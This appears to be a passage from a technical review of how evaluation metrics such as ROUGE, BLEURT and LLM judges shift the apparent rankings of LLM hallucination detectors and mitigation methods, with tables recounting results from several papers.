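Some detectors depend on answer length by construction. The simplest uses the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81 for two tokens, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty. The longest answer looks the least certain, even though every token was equally probable.

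Perplexity is meant to fix this by averaging over tokens, so all three answers have the same perplexity. But *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) shows that even methods that correct for length can still have a length bias. One possible reason is that long answers contain a larger share of predictable words, such as "the" or a name repeated from the question, which lower the average uncertainty.

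*The Illusion of Progress* reports the correlation between answer length and the scores of six detectors. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the scores rise or fall with length in a straight line. LogDet is a measure similar to eRank.

| Detector | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
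| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |

EigenScore and eRank correlate strongly with length for both models. For perplexity and length-normalized entropy, the direction of the correlation depends on the model, so a researcher can't assume that a detector's length bias on one model will hold on another.

If Mistral's perplexity falls with answer length and ROUGE labels long answers as wrong, perplexity should do badly under ROUGE labels, yet its AUROC on NQ-Open without examples is 0.852. The researchers may have scored each detector in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. None of the 216 AUROCs for individual datasets in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, even though 12 lie between 0.50 and 0.52. With that many so close to chance, some would normally fall just below 0.5. If the researchers did choose the direction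 this way, a detector could benefit from ROUGE's length bias whether its scores rise or fall with length.

### Metrics that respond to length

Because ROUGE-L F1 is calculated from word counts, long answers score badly against short references, and both research teams observed this in their data. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold of 0.3, whether or not they were correct. Santilli and colleagues plotted scores against length for answers on which all four annotators agreed. ROUGE-L F1 gave higher scores to short answers, while AlignScore separated correct from wrong answers at every length.

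If length affects both the labels and the detectors, a detector that only measures length should do well. *The Illusion of Progress* tested three such baselines: the length of a single answer, the average length of ten answers to the same question, and how much those ten lengths vary. The table compares the single-answer baseline with the best of the six detectors above, using prompts that contain no examples.

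| Model and dataset | Length, ROUGE labels | Best other detector, ROUGE labels | Length, judge labels | Best other detector, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.616 | 0.742 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.777 | 0.754 | 0.622 | 0.705 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.691 | 0.832 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.634 | 0.729 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.860 | 0.803 | 0.624 | 0.701 |
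| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.929 | 0.851 | 0.673 | 0.707 |

Under ROUGE labels, the length of a single answer scores higher than all six detectors in five of the six rows. In the remaining row, Llama on TriviaQA, the average length of ten answers scores highest, at 0.771. Under the judge's labels, no length baseline scores highest in any row. With five examples in the prompt, which make the answers more like the references, a length baseline scores highest under ROUGE for Mistral on all three datasets but never for Llama.

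A length bias could also explain why earlier studies disagreed about which detectors work. In *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks*, a 2024 workshop paper, Santilli and colleagues repeated the evaluation under two protocols from earlier work. They attribute the conflicting results to answer length, which affects both an overlap metric and some of the detectors and so creates a spurious correlation between them. They suggest that the same effect may have inflated the ranking of whole-answer probability in *LM-Polygraph*, a 2023 comparison by Fadeeva and colleagues.

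### Repeating an answer without changing its facts

*The Illusion of Progress* also duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding or removing claims. The AUROC still rose on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
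| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

If the researchers relabelled the repeated answers with ROUGE, the word-count formula could explain the result. After four repetitions, an answer that contains the reference passes the threshold of 0.3 only if the original was at most about 13% longer than the reference. If the reference is "Paris", for example, the answer "Paris" would still pass, but "It is Paris" would not. The labels would then mostly separate bare answers from longer ones, which is easy for a detector that responds to length.

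The paper doesn't name the detector in this experiment. It was probably perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match the main results for perplexity without examples in the prompt. But the starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, while perplexity's AUROC in the main results is only 0.516, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't repeat the experiment with judge labels or report results for other detectors. The experiment is good evidence that repetition can raise an AUROC based on ROUGE, but it doesn't show which detectors gain most.

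### Are wrong answers really longer?

The length baselines might also do well for the legitimate reason that wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* finds that wrong answers are longer even when a judge supplies the labels. The researchers asked Mistral the same questions with four different instructions about length. The paper gives no unit for the lengths in the table.

| Instruction | Average length, correct answers | Average length, wrong answers | Accuracy |
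|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as briefly as possible | 29.5 | 65.7 | 69.7% |
| Answer in few words | 28.7 | 60.3 | 69.8% |
| No instruction about length | 104.2 | 140.7 | 63.4% |
| Answer in detail | 196.9 | 197.1 | 60.4% |

When the instruction asked for a brief answer, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. The researchers suggest that the model follows such instructions more reliably when it is confident. The difference disappeared when the instruction asked for detail. The middle half of the correct detailed answers had lengths between 181 and 212. This narrow range suggests a limit on output length, which could have hidden any difference.

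The paper is inconsistent about what causes this pattern. In the main text, it calls length a contributing cause of hallucination, because accuracy fell as the requested length increased. In an appendix, it says that length is not a direct cause and that models often answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. The appendix is more convincing, because asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and each additional claim is another chance for error.

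Santilli and colleagues found less support for length as a useful signal. Averaged over four models and four datasets, their length baselines were competitive under lexical-overlap and learned metrics but came last under LLM judges. Length may have been a weaker sign of confidence in their study because their prompt asked for a complete sentence, so a model that was sure of an answer couldn't reply with one word.

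Results from Ielanskyi and colleagues fall between these two. They compared 14 detectors, including two length baselines, and averaged the results over several LLM judges. Answer length ranked among the top three detectors in 31% of their question-answering tests, against 21% expected from a random ordering. When they chose the metric that most favored length, the share rose to 56%.

Wrong answers are longer in some experiments, but this can't explain the results under ROUGE. If ROUGE's labels were the judge's labels plus random errors, the AUROC of answer length would be closer to 0.5 under ROUGE than under the judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the AUROC was further from 0.5 under ROUGE in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

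For Mistral on NQ-Open without examples, the judge marked 61.0% of the answers wrong and ROUGE rejected 92.2%, so at most 66% of the rejected answers were wrong by the judge's standard. Even if every answer that ROUGE accepted was correct, random errors would have reduced the AUROC of length from 0.634 to 0.59 or lower, but the reported figure with ROUGE labels is 0.934.

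## How often does the metric change which detector wins?

A shared bias can push one detector past another only if its effect is larger than the gap between them. Several papers report results for the same detectors under more than one kind of label, so we can count how many pairs of detectors change order. A pair changes order when the detector with the higher AUROC under one label has the lower AUROC under the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would change order.

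### Six detectors under ROUGE and a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tests six detectors on two models and three datasets, with labels from both ROUGE and an LLM judge. This gives 90 pairs of detectors to compare, 15 for each combination of model and dataset. One pair ties under ROUGE. In a count from the paper's table, 25 of the other 89 (28%) change order when the labels come from the judge instead of ROUGE. The next table breaks this down for prompts without examples and gives each winner's AUROC.

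| Model and dataset | First under ROUGE | First under the judge | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | eRank, 0.825 | Semantic entropy, 0.742 | 5 of 15 |
| Llama, SQuAD | eRank, 0.754 | Semantic entropy, 0.705 | 5 of 15 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, 0.769 | Semantic entropy, 0.832 | 2 of 15 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | eRank, 0.925 | Semantic entropy, 0.729 | 4 of 15 |
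| Mistral, SQuAD | EigenScore, 0.803 | Semantic entropy, 0.701 | 2 of 15 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | eRank, 0.851 | Semantic entropy, 0.707 | 7 of 14 |

The winner changes in five of the six rows. Semantic entropy ranks first in all six under the judge but in only one under ROUGE. These counts leave out the length baselines, which would rank first under ROUGE in every row.

Mistral's answers to NQ-Open show how the order changes within a single row.

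| Detector | AUROC under ROUGE | Rank | AUROC under the judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 1 | 0.678 | 2 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 2 | 0.669 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 3 | 0.584 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 4 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 5 | 0.645 | 4 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 6 | 0.508 | 6 |

All six detectors score lower under the judge, by between 0.073 and 0.268. Semantic entropy drops by 0.107 but still moves from fourth place to first, because the three detectors above it each drop by at least 0.204.

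Some of the 25 reversals could be due to chance. Each dataset has roughly 4,000 questions, so an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, and the paper reports single runs without error bars. In 15 of the 25, however, the two detectors differ by at least 0.02 under both labels. The reversals are also not independent, since a detector that drops three places reverses three pairs.

Most reversals involve eRank or EigenScore, the detectors whose scores rise most consistently with answer length. Of the 54 pairs that include either one, 20 change order (37%), compared with five of the other 35 (14%). Semantic entropy moves ahead of the other detector under the judge in all 12 reversals that include it.

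The choice of metric changed what researchers concluded about eRank, which they had adapted as a new hallucination detector. When they scored it with ROUGE, it beat five other methods in four of the six tests. When they used a judge instead, they found that it did not track hallucinations consistently across datasets and settings, and they now present it as a negative result. If they had used only ROUGE, they could have published it as a promising new method.

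In the five rows where the winner changes, a developer who chose the detector with the best ROUGE result would get one that performs 0.05 to 0.11 worse than semantic entropy by the judge's labels.

Even if each detector's AUROCs are averaged over the three datasets for each model, eight of the 30 detector pairs (27%) still change order when the metric changes. For Llama, the judge's labels put the six detectors in the same order on all three datasets, while ROUGE puts them in a different order on TriviaQA than on the other two. This consistency is encouraging, but a judge that made the same kind of mistake on every dataset could also produce it. The stronger reason to prefer the judge's ranking is that its labels agreed more closely with human annotators.

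### Where the 45.9% comes from

The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9% for some established detectors when a judge replaces ROUGE. The 45.9% figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That drop of 0.268 is 31.5% of the starting value. The 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the lower value, 0.584.

Dividing by the final value makes every fall look larger. By this method, a detector whose AUROC fell from a perfect 1 to 0.5 would have dropped by 100%. The paper also doesn't use the method consistently. For eRank on Llama, one table gives an average change of −20.2%, while another gives −16.7% from the same average AUROCs, 0.765 and 0.638, because it divides by the ROUGE value instead.

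Neither percentage describes the loss well, because a useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.352 above chance to 0.084 above chance, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations. The correction changes the headline number, but the fall is still very large.

The claim in the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too broad. Of the 36 AUROCs for the six detectors without examples, 28 are lower under the judge and eight are higher. For Llama, length-normalized entropy improves on all three datasets, and perplexity and semantic entropy also improve on TriviaQA.

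The paper also reports larger discrepancies with PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is partly because PRAUC depends on the share of answers labelled as hallucinated. A detector that guesses at random gets a PRAUC equal to that share. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the share is 92.2% under ROUGE and 61.0% under the judge, so switching labels would lower the detector's PRAUC from about 0.92 to 0.61 without any change in the detector. AUROC doesn't have this problem, so it is better for comparing labels.

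### Examples in the prompt narrow the gap

When the researchers repeated the experiment with five worked examples in the prompt, the average difference between a detector's two AUROCs shrank for both models. The effect on the rankings was different, based on a count from the paper's full results.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Average difference between the two AUROCs | Pairs that change order | Datasets where the winner changes |
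|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.062 | 12 of 45 | 2 of 3 |
| Llama | Five | 0.034 | 6 of 44 | 0 of 3 |
| Mistral | None | 0.123 | 13 of 44 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral | Five | 0.086 | 18 of 45 | 3 of 3 |

For Llama, the examples halved the number of reversals. Perplexity came first under both labels on NQ-Open and SQuAD. On TriviaQA, it tied with semantic entropy under ROUGE, and semantic entropy won under the judge. For Mistral, the number of reversals rose from 13 to 18, and the winner changed from eRank to semantic entropy on every dataset.

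A smaller gap between the labels can still reverse the ranking of more pairs of detectors if the detectors' scores are closer together. On SQuAD with Mistral, AUROCs under the judge's labels ranged from 0.500 to 0.701 without examples and from 0.631 to 0.698 with them, and the number of reversals rose from two to seven. Some detectors also became more sensitive to the choice of label when examples were added. For length-normalized entropy on Mistral, the average drop in AUROC from ROUGE to the judge grew from 6.8% to 12.5%, so the paper's statement that examples "consistently" make evaluations more reliable is wrong for this detector.

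In total, 24 of 89 pairs change order with examples in the prompt and 25 of 89 without them. Adding examples is an easy improvement and worked well for Llama, but it doesn't guarantee that ROUGE and a judge will agree on the best detector.

### Rankings across more metrics and detectors

Santilli and colleagues ranked eight detectors under seven metrics, using averages over four models and four datasets, and the order changed with the metric. Whole-answer probability, perplexity and probes varied most in relative performance. Because each average covers 16 combinations of model and dataset, an unusual result on one dataset is unlikely to explain the changes.

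The rankings were more stable across the LLM judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall, the three metrics that agreed best with the human annotators. The AUROCs still varied somewhat, as we would expect if these metrics made mostly random errors. The judge and AlignScore are both trained language models, so they could share some errors. ROUGE-L recall only counts words, so its agreement with the other two is better evidence that their shared ranking is roughly right.

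Ielanskyi and colleagues compared how pairs of metrics ranked the detectors, using Spearman's rank correlation. On CoQA and SQuAD, the metrics fell into two groups, LLM judges and metrics that count words or word sequences. Metrics in the same group tended to rank the detectors similarly. Some versions of ROUGE gave exactly the same ranking as ROUGE-1, a correlation of 1, because most references had only one or two words. A paper that repeats its ROUGE-1 results with another version of ROUGE on such a dataset therefore adds almost no evidence that its ranking holds under other metrics.

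The judges' rankings were closer to those from BLEU and ROUGE-2 than to those from other versions of ROUGE, although BLEU and ROUGE-2 reject very short answers even when they are perfect. Two metrics can evidently produce similar rankings when one labels many answers badly, so agreement between rankings is weaker evidence of a metric's accuracy than agreement with human labels.

The other surprise was AlignScore, which formed a group of its own in these experiments, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that its rankings were similar to the judge's. Ielanskyi and colleagues used AlignScore's smaller "base" model with default settings, and they say that adjustments might bring it closer to the other metrics. The two studies also used different datasets and detectors. Until someone tests these explanations, it is risky to assume that AlignScore will rank detectors as a judge would.

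### Choosing the most flattering metric

A researcher who can choose among several metrics can pick the one that makes a new detector look best. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues found the metric and settings that most improved the ranking of each of 14 detectors. They then compared how often each detector placed in the top three under those choices with how often it did when they averaged over several LLM judges.

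| Detector | Share of top-three places, average of judges | Share with the most favorable metric |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length-normalized semantic entropy | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

All 14 detectors gained except TokenSAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. Perplexity went from ranking in the top three in one test out of eight to doing so in almost half. The detector that uses only the least probable token in an answer gained even more.

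The shares for all 14 detectors add up to about 5.3 top-three places per test, but a single metric allows only three. If every research team picked the metric that suited its own detector, their papers would contain many claims that could not all be true under any one metric.

The exact size of perplexity's gain is uncertain because its two shares may come from different numbers of tests, a difference the paper doesn't explain. Every share in the column for judges is a multiple of one sixteenth, but perplexity's share in the other column, 0.444, is not. It would fit four tests out of nine or eight out of 18. The gains for the lowest token probability and the probability of the most likely answer don't have this problem, and they are nearly as large or larger.

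The experiment shows what researchers could achieve by reporting selectively, but not how often they do it. A team could also benefit unintentionally, for example by adopting a metric from earlier work that happens to favor the kind of detector it is developing.

### HaloScope under BLEURT and ROUGE-L

Some papers repeat their results under a second metric to show that the first one didn't determine the outcome. Du and colleagues do this with ROUGE-L in an appendix to *HaloScope*, for one of their four models (a chat version of Llama 2) and two of their four datasets. They conclude that the results are robust to the change.

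HaloScope comes first under both metrics on both datasets, but its lead on TruthfulQA depends heavily on the metric. The lexical similarity baseline samples ten answers to a question and measures how many words they share. HaloScope beats it by 22.95 points under BLEURT and 6.38 points under ROUGE-L. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA, in percent, for seven of the 11 detectors. CCS* trains a classifier on the model's internal state to be logically consistent.

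| Detector | BLEURT labels | ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 74.16 |
| CCS* | 67.95 | 60.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 47.01 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 61.51 | 44.77 |
| Perplexity | 56.77 | 42.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 55.69 | 67.78 |
| EigenScore | 51.93 | 67.31 |

HaloScope lost only 4.48 points. Its lead over lexical similarity shrank mainly because lexical similarity gained 12.09. Lexical similarity uses ROUGE-L to compare the sampled answers with each other, so under ROUGE-L labels, the same formula produces both the detector's score and the labels used to evaluate it. This could create a shared bias, but it can't be the whole explanation, because EigenScore gained 15.38 points without using ROUGE.

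HaloScope's lead over the runner-up shrank less, from 10.69 points to 6.38, because the runner-up changed from CCS* to lexical similarity. HaloScope ranks first among the 11 detectors under both metrics.

Switching between BLEURT and ROUGE-L changes the order of 26 of the 55 pairs of detectors (47%). HaloScope wins all ten of its pairs under both metrics, so the changes are all among the 45 pairs formed by the other ten detectors. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of those 45, slightly fewer than 26. One pair that changes order is semantic entropy and EigenScore. Semantic entropy wins by 10 points under BLEURT and loses by 20 points under ROUGE-L. Three detectors based on uncertainty even fall below 50%, which means they give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones more often than not.

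The TruthfulQA test set has only about 200 questions, so a single AUROC has a standard error of about four points. Du and colleagues also report BLEURT results for a second random split of the data, which show roughly how much the order changes when the metric stays the same. On TruthfulQA, the new split reverses 11 of the 55 pairs, compared with 26 for the new metric. On TyDi QA, which has more than four times as many questions, the new split and the new metric each reverse only two pairs.

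The results differ sharply between the datasets, even though the model, the detectors and the two metrics are the same. TyDi QA provides a passage that contains the answer, which leaves less room for different wording, and many of the detectors there differ widely in performance. TruthfulQA is an unusual test for detectors based on uncertainty, because a model may confidently repeat a misconception it has learned well. Ielanskyi and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their statistics because they were unsure which kind of uncertainty corresponds to correctness on its questions.

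Here, "robust" means that the proposed method ranks first under two metrics that both measure similarity to a true reference. This doesn't show that the size of its lead, the order of the other detectors, or either set of labels is accurate, because two similarity metrics can mark many of the same correct answers as wrong.

### Newer detectors with labels from a language model

*Shaking to Reveal* proposes a detector called SSP, which adds a short piece of distracting text after an answer and measures how much the model's internal state changes. The paper's main labels come from DeepSeek-V3, a language model that scores how similar an answer is to the reference. An answer counts as true if its score exceeds 0.5. The paper states that its results are also robust under ROUGE and BLEURT.

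Under the main labels, SSP has the highest average AUROC for both models in the study. It scores 75.38% on Llama 3, compared with 71.66% for the next best detector, and 72.72% on Qwen2.5, compared with 69.13%. But it comes first in only five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On CoQA with Llama 3, it scores 75.02%, while SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers, scores 78.67%. So even under the main labels, the paper's claim that SSP outperforms all baselines across datasets holds for the average but not for every dataset.

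Robustness is also harder to interpret for a detector that learns from labels. SSP trains on 100 labelled answers, so if the researchers retrain it for each metric, it can learn that metric's errors, as any probe can. Its first place under three metrics would then partly reflect this training, which gives it an advantage over detectors that don't use labels, such as perplexity. A fairer test would train every version on the same human labels, or at least train on one metric's labels and test on another's. The problem is smaller in comparisons with other trained detectors, such as the linear probe that came second on Llama 3.

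*Shaking to Reveal* also shows how uncertain an older ranking can be. In HaloScope's original paper, which used BLEURT labels and Llama 2, HaloScope beat every other detector on TriviaQA. In *Shaking to Reveal*, it comes 11th out of 13 on TriviaQA with Llama 3, scoring 63.70% to semantic entropy's 78.53%. The model changed along with the label, so the metric may not be the reason for HaloScope's lower rank.

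The 2026 detector for reasoning models by Zhang and colleagues raises a different concern, because a language model can be used in both training and testing. Their method slightly disturbs the reasoning model's internal state to get alternative answers, then trains a small network to place those that agree with the original close together and those that disagree further apart. They expect true answers to survive small disturbances better than hallucinated ones. On TruthfulQA, they report an AUROC of 86.64%, an improvement of 19.79% over using the unmodified internal state.

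The network is trained without correctness labels, so it can't learn a judge's errors as directly as SSP might. But the detector's measured performance would still be inflated if the language models that check agreement and correctness both accept vague answers too readily. The alternatives to a vague answer would often count as agreeing with it, making it look stable, and the judge would also be more likely to mark it correct.

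Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the detector's error rate, which depends on how well the network separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones and how well an answer's stability predicts its truthfulness label. The proof holds for any label, so it doesn't rule out this problem. A useful check would take the agreement rule and the correctness labels from different sources, with humans supplying at least the labels.

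Few datasets allow a direct test of how labelling errors affect detectors, because the test needs both accurate and inaccurate labels for the same answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one, TRIVIA+. It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied by a search, so it mainly tests faithfulness to those documents. Human annotators checked the answers, and the researchers then added three sets of deliberately noisy labels and found that noisy labels hinder detection. Because the errors in these sets depend on the answer and are not purely random, researchers could also use TRIVIA+ to measure how often such errors change the ranking of detectors, taking the ranking under the human labels as correct.

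## How often does the metric change whether a mitigation method appears to work?

A mitigation method changes a model's answers, often including their length, their wording or the number of refusals, so it can also change the metric's error rates. Detectors don't change the answers, so every detector in a comparison is tested on the same answers and labels.

No one appears to have published a count of how often changing the metric changes a mitigation paper's result. The available evidence is limited to one large study that tested three influences on hallucination under nine metrics, and a few papers that scored the same mitigation methods both by similarity and by some measure of truth or faithfulness.

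### Three influences under nine metrics

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning, model size and decoding method affect hallucination scores. They had 37 models answer questions from TruthfulQA and continue conversations from FaithDial. Testing three factors on two datasets gave six tests for each metric. For decoding, they compared greedy decoding and beam search, which look for the most probable text, with sampling, which picks words partly at random.

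The table gives the p-values for the four similarity metrics and the LLM judge. Values of 0.05 or more, which count as no detectable effect, are in bold.

| Metric | Tuning, TruthfulQA | Size, TruthfulQA | Decoding, TruthfulQA | Tuning, FaithDial | Size, FaithDial | Decoding, FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | <0.001 | 0.028 | <0.001 | 0.013 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| SacreBLEU | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | **0.246** | <0.001 | <0.001 |
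| BERTScore | <0.001 | **0.218** | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
| K-BERTScore | <0.001 | **0.120** | <0.001 | **0.116** | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| LLM judge | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The judge detects an effect in all six tests. The similarity metrics miss it in four of 24 comparisons, though ROUGE-L misses none. The other four metrics, which use trained networks to check consistency or support, miss it in three of 24, so the two groups perform about equally well. Kulkarni and colleagues' table shows that ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU and two of the trained metrics detected an effect of model size on both datasets, which contradicts their statement that only the judge did so consistently.

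These tests probably understate the disagreement, because a p-value does not show the direction of an effect. On FaithDial, the decoding method had a significant effect under all five metrics in the table. Greedy decoding and beam search did better than sampling under most metrics, but this pattern did not hold under BERTScore and K-BERTScore. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that greedy and beam search made some models repeat themselves. The five metrics would count as agreeing here, even though a developer could choose a different decoding method depending on which metric they used.

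Google's Gemma models are a clearer case. They got low K-BERTScores but good scores from the judge and from Critic, the classifier trained to spot unfaithful responses. The researchers read the responses and found that these models tended to decline to answer. A refusal makes no false claim, but it gets a low similarity score because it has little in common with text that contains the answer.

The judge's instructions probably helped the Gemma models too. The judge had to choose one of five descriptions of a response, and none of them covered refusals. Only two counted as hallucination: the response disagrees with the correct answers, or it is consistent with them but says more. A refusal therefore didn't fit either hallucination category, but a correct answer with an extra true detail fit the second. This favors models that say little, so the judge's results in this study can't show which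 metric was accurate for Gemma.

### A count from four papers

A more direct test is to check whether a similarity metric and a separate measure of truth or faithfulness rank the mitigation methods within a paper in the same order. The count below covers four papers that each compare at least two methods with an unmodified model, report both kinds of score, and publish the scores of every method.

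- Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, tested ways of making ChatGPT more truthful on TruthfulQA. Their own method, Rowen, searches the web only when the model gives inconsistent answers to the same question in different languages or when another model disagrees with it. The measure of truth is GPT-judge, rebuilt from a newer OpenAI model.
- Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025), in *MEDHEVAL*, tested seven methods on two medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated hallucination from 0 to 5.
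- Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, proposed CoCoA, a decoding method that avoids wordings on which the model's middle layers disagree. They tested it on questions and summaries, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.
- Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, trained small models to write more faithful summaries and gave each version a faithfulness score.

The count uses ROUGE-L as the similarity metric wherever a paper reports it. For two question-answering datasets in *Listen to the Layers*, it uses F1, which measures shared words. That paper also tests several versions of CoCoA, but the count includes only the version in its main tables for these tasks. This avoids counting near-duplicates. It also excludes two versions whose scores on one dataset are identical for two different models, which looks like a copying error.

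Pairs are counted as they were for detectors, with the unmodified model included as a method and ties left out. The last column counts how often a method looks better than the unmodified model under one score and worse under the other.

| Paper | Combinations of model and dataset | Pairs that change order | Combinations where the winner changes | Methods that switch between helpful and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
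| Ding and colleagues | 1 | 35 of 91 | 1 | 7 of 13 |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 | 7 of 54 | 0 | 1 of 13 |
| Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 6 | 12 of 36 | 5 | 9 of 18 |
| Lakara and colleagues | 4 | 7 of 26 | 1 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 13 | 61 of 207 (29%) | 7 | 17 of 59 (29%) |

This is a convenience sample, so 29% is not an estimate for the whole field. Papers that report two kinds of score may differ from papers that report one, and one paper, by Ding and colleagues, supplies almost half of the pairs. Without it, both percentages fall to 22%. The count also leaves out the test of worked examples in *The Illusion of Progress*. That paper set out to expose ROUGE's failures, so including the test would have raised the total.

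The differences between papers are more informative than the total. The share of methods that appear helpful under one metric and harmful under another ranges from none in *TrueBrief* to more than half in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

### Clear reversals and near-ties

In Ding and colleagues' results, plain ChatGPT scores higher on ROUGE-L than all 13 attempts to improve it, but seven of the 13 score higher than plain ChatGPT on GPT-judge. The table shows a selection of these methods, including Multi-agent Debate, in which several copies of the model discuss their answers; LUQ, which uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to look something up; and Factool, which checks answers with external tools.

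| Method | GPT-judge | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, unmodified | 47.92 | 31.31 | 10.17 |
| Rowen, both checks | 59.34 | 31.15 | 15.27 |
| Rowen, language check only | 57.39 | 24.16 | 7.60 |
| Rowen, second-model check only | 56.29 | 22.36 | 6.85 |
| LUQ | 55.08 | 21.44 | 5.79 |
| Multi-agent Debate | 50.83 | 21.05 | 3.94 |
| Factool | 34.50 | 12.22 | 1.34 |

Two of the seven reversals depend on very small differences. The full version of Rowen scores only 0.16 points below plain ChatGPT under ROUGE-L, and CoVe, a method not shown here, scores only 0.09 points above plain ChatGPT under GPT-judge. The reversals are much clearer for LUQ and the two partial versions of Rowen, which gain between 7 and 10 points under GPT-judge and lose between 7 and 10 under ROUGE-L.

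Results on another dataset, StrategyQA, suggest that the judge was more accurate than ROUGE-L about these three methods. Its questions are yes-or-no, so the length and wording of an answer can't affect its label. Plain ChatGPT got 61.4% right, LUQ 71.0%, and the two partial versions of Rowen 74.0% and 72.4%. StrategyQA is a different task, but a researcher with only the ROUGE-L scores would have discarded three methods that seem to work.

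Scoring with BLEU instead of GPT-judge leaves the same method in first place but changes the order of 33 of the 91 pairs, almost as many as ROUGE-L does. It also changes whether a method appears to help in seven of 13 cases. With HaloScope, too, much of the ranking changes with the metric while the top method stays the same.

Apart from the metric, the size of Rowen's gain depends on the baseline. Ding and colleagues report that Rowen beats the previous best method by 16.74%, but this is the relative gain over Multi-agent Debate. LUQ does better than Multi-agent Debate in the same table, and Rowen's gain over LUQ is 4.26 points, or 7.7% in relative terms.

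The reversals in *Listen to the Layers* are mostly near-ties. Each dataset contributes up to 1,000 examples, so a judged percentage has a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points. In seven of the nine cases where a method switches between helpful and harmful, the judged difference is below two points. The other two cases involve a Mistral model summarizing BBC news articles (the XSum dataset). CoCoA and an older decoding method called DoLa gain 5.4 and 4.4 points there under the judge, but lose 0.009 and 0.002 on ROUGE-L, which is scored from 0 to 1.

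Near-ties still matter when a paper bases a claim on them. On Natural Questions, the set of Google queries from which NQ-Open is drawn, CoCoA has the highest F1 score, at 0.739 compared with 0.711 for the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B. Subbalakshmi and colleagues write that it also leads in judged truthfulness on this dataset, but their table gives 89.0% for CoCoA and 89.8% for the unmodified model. The difference is too small to show that CoCoA does harm, but it does not support the claim that CoCoA made the answers more truthful.

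Two measures of factual correctness can also disagree, even when the same language model supplies both. When Llama 3 summarizes XSum articles, DoLa does slightly worse than the unmodified model if Gemini judges each summary as a whole. DoLa does better on FActScore, which splits a text into separate claims and checks each one, and also on ROUGE-L. The count above uses the whole-summary judgments, so it includes this case as a reversal, but it would have been an agreement if the count had used FActScore.

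### Refusals

A model can give fewer false answers by answering fewer questions. *Listen to the Layers* reports enough detail to distinguish this from a real improvement. In its TruthfulQA experiment, the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and the judge counted refusals as truthful, as Lin and colleagues had. The table splits the results for Qwen2.5-14B into refusals, true answers and false answers. Diver, another decoding method, favors text closely tied to the input.

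| Decoding method | Reported truthfulness | Refused | True answers | False answers | True share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.00% | 22.50% | 46.50% | 31.00% | 60% |
| Diver | 65.75% | 11.75% | 54.00% | 34.25% | 61% |
| CoCoA | 74.75% | 38.50% | 36.25% | 25.25% | 59% |
| DoLa | 82.75% | 54.50% | 28.25% | 17.25% | 62% |

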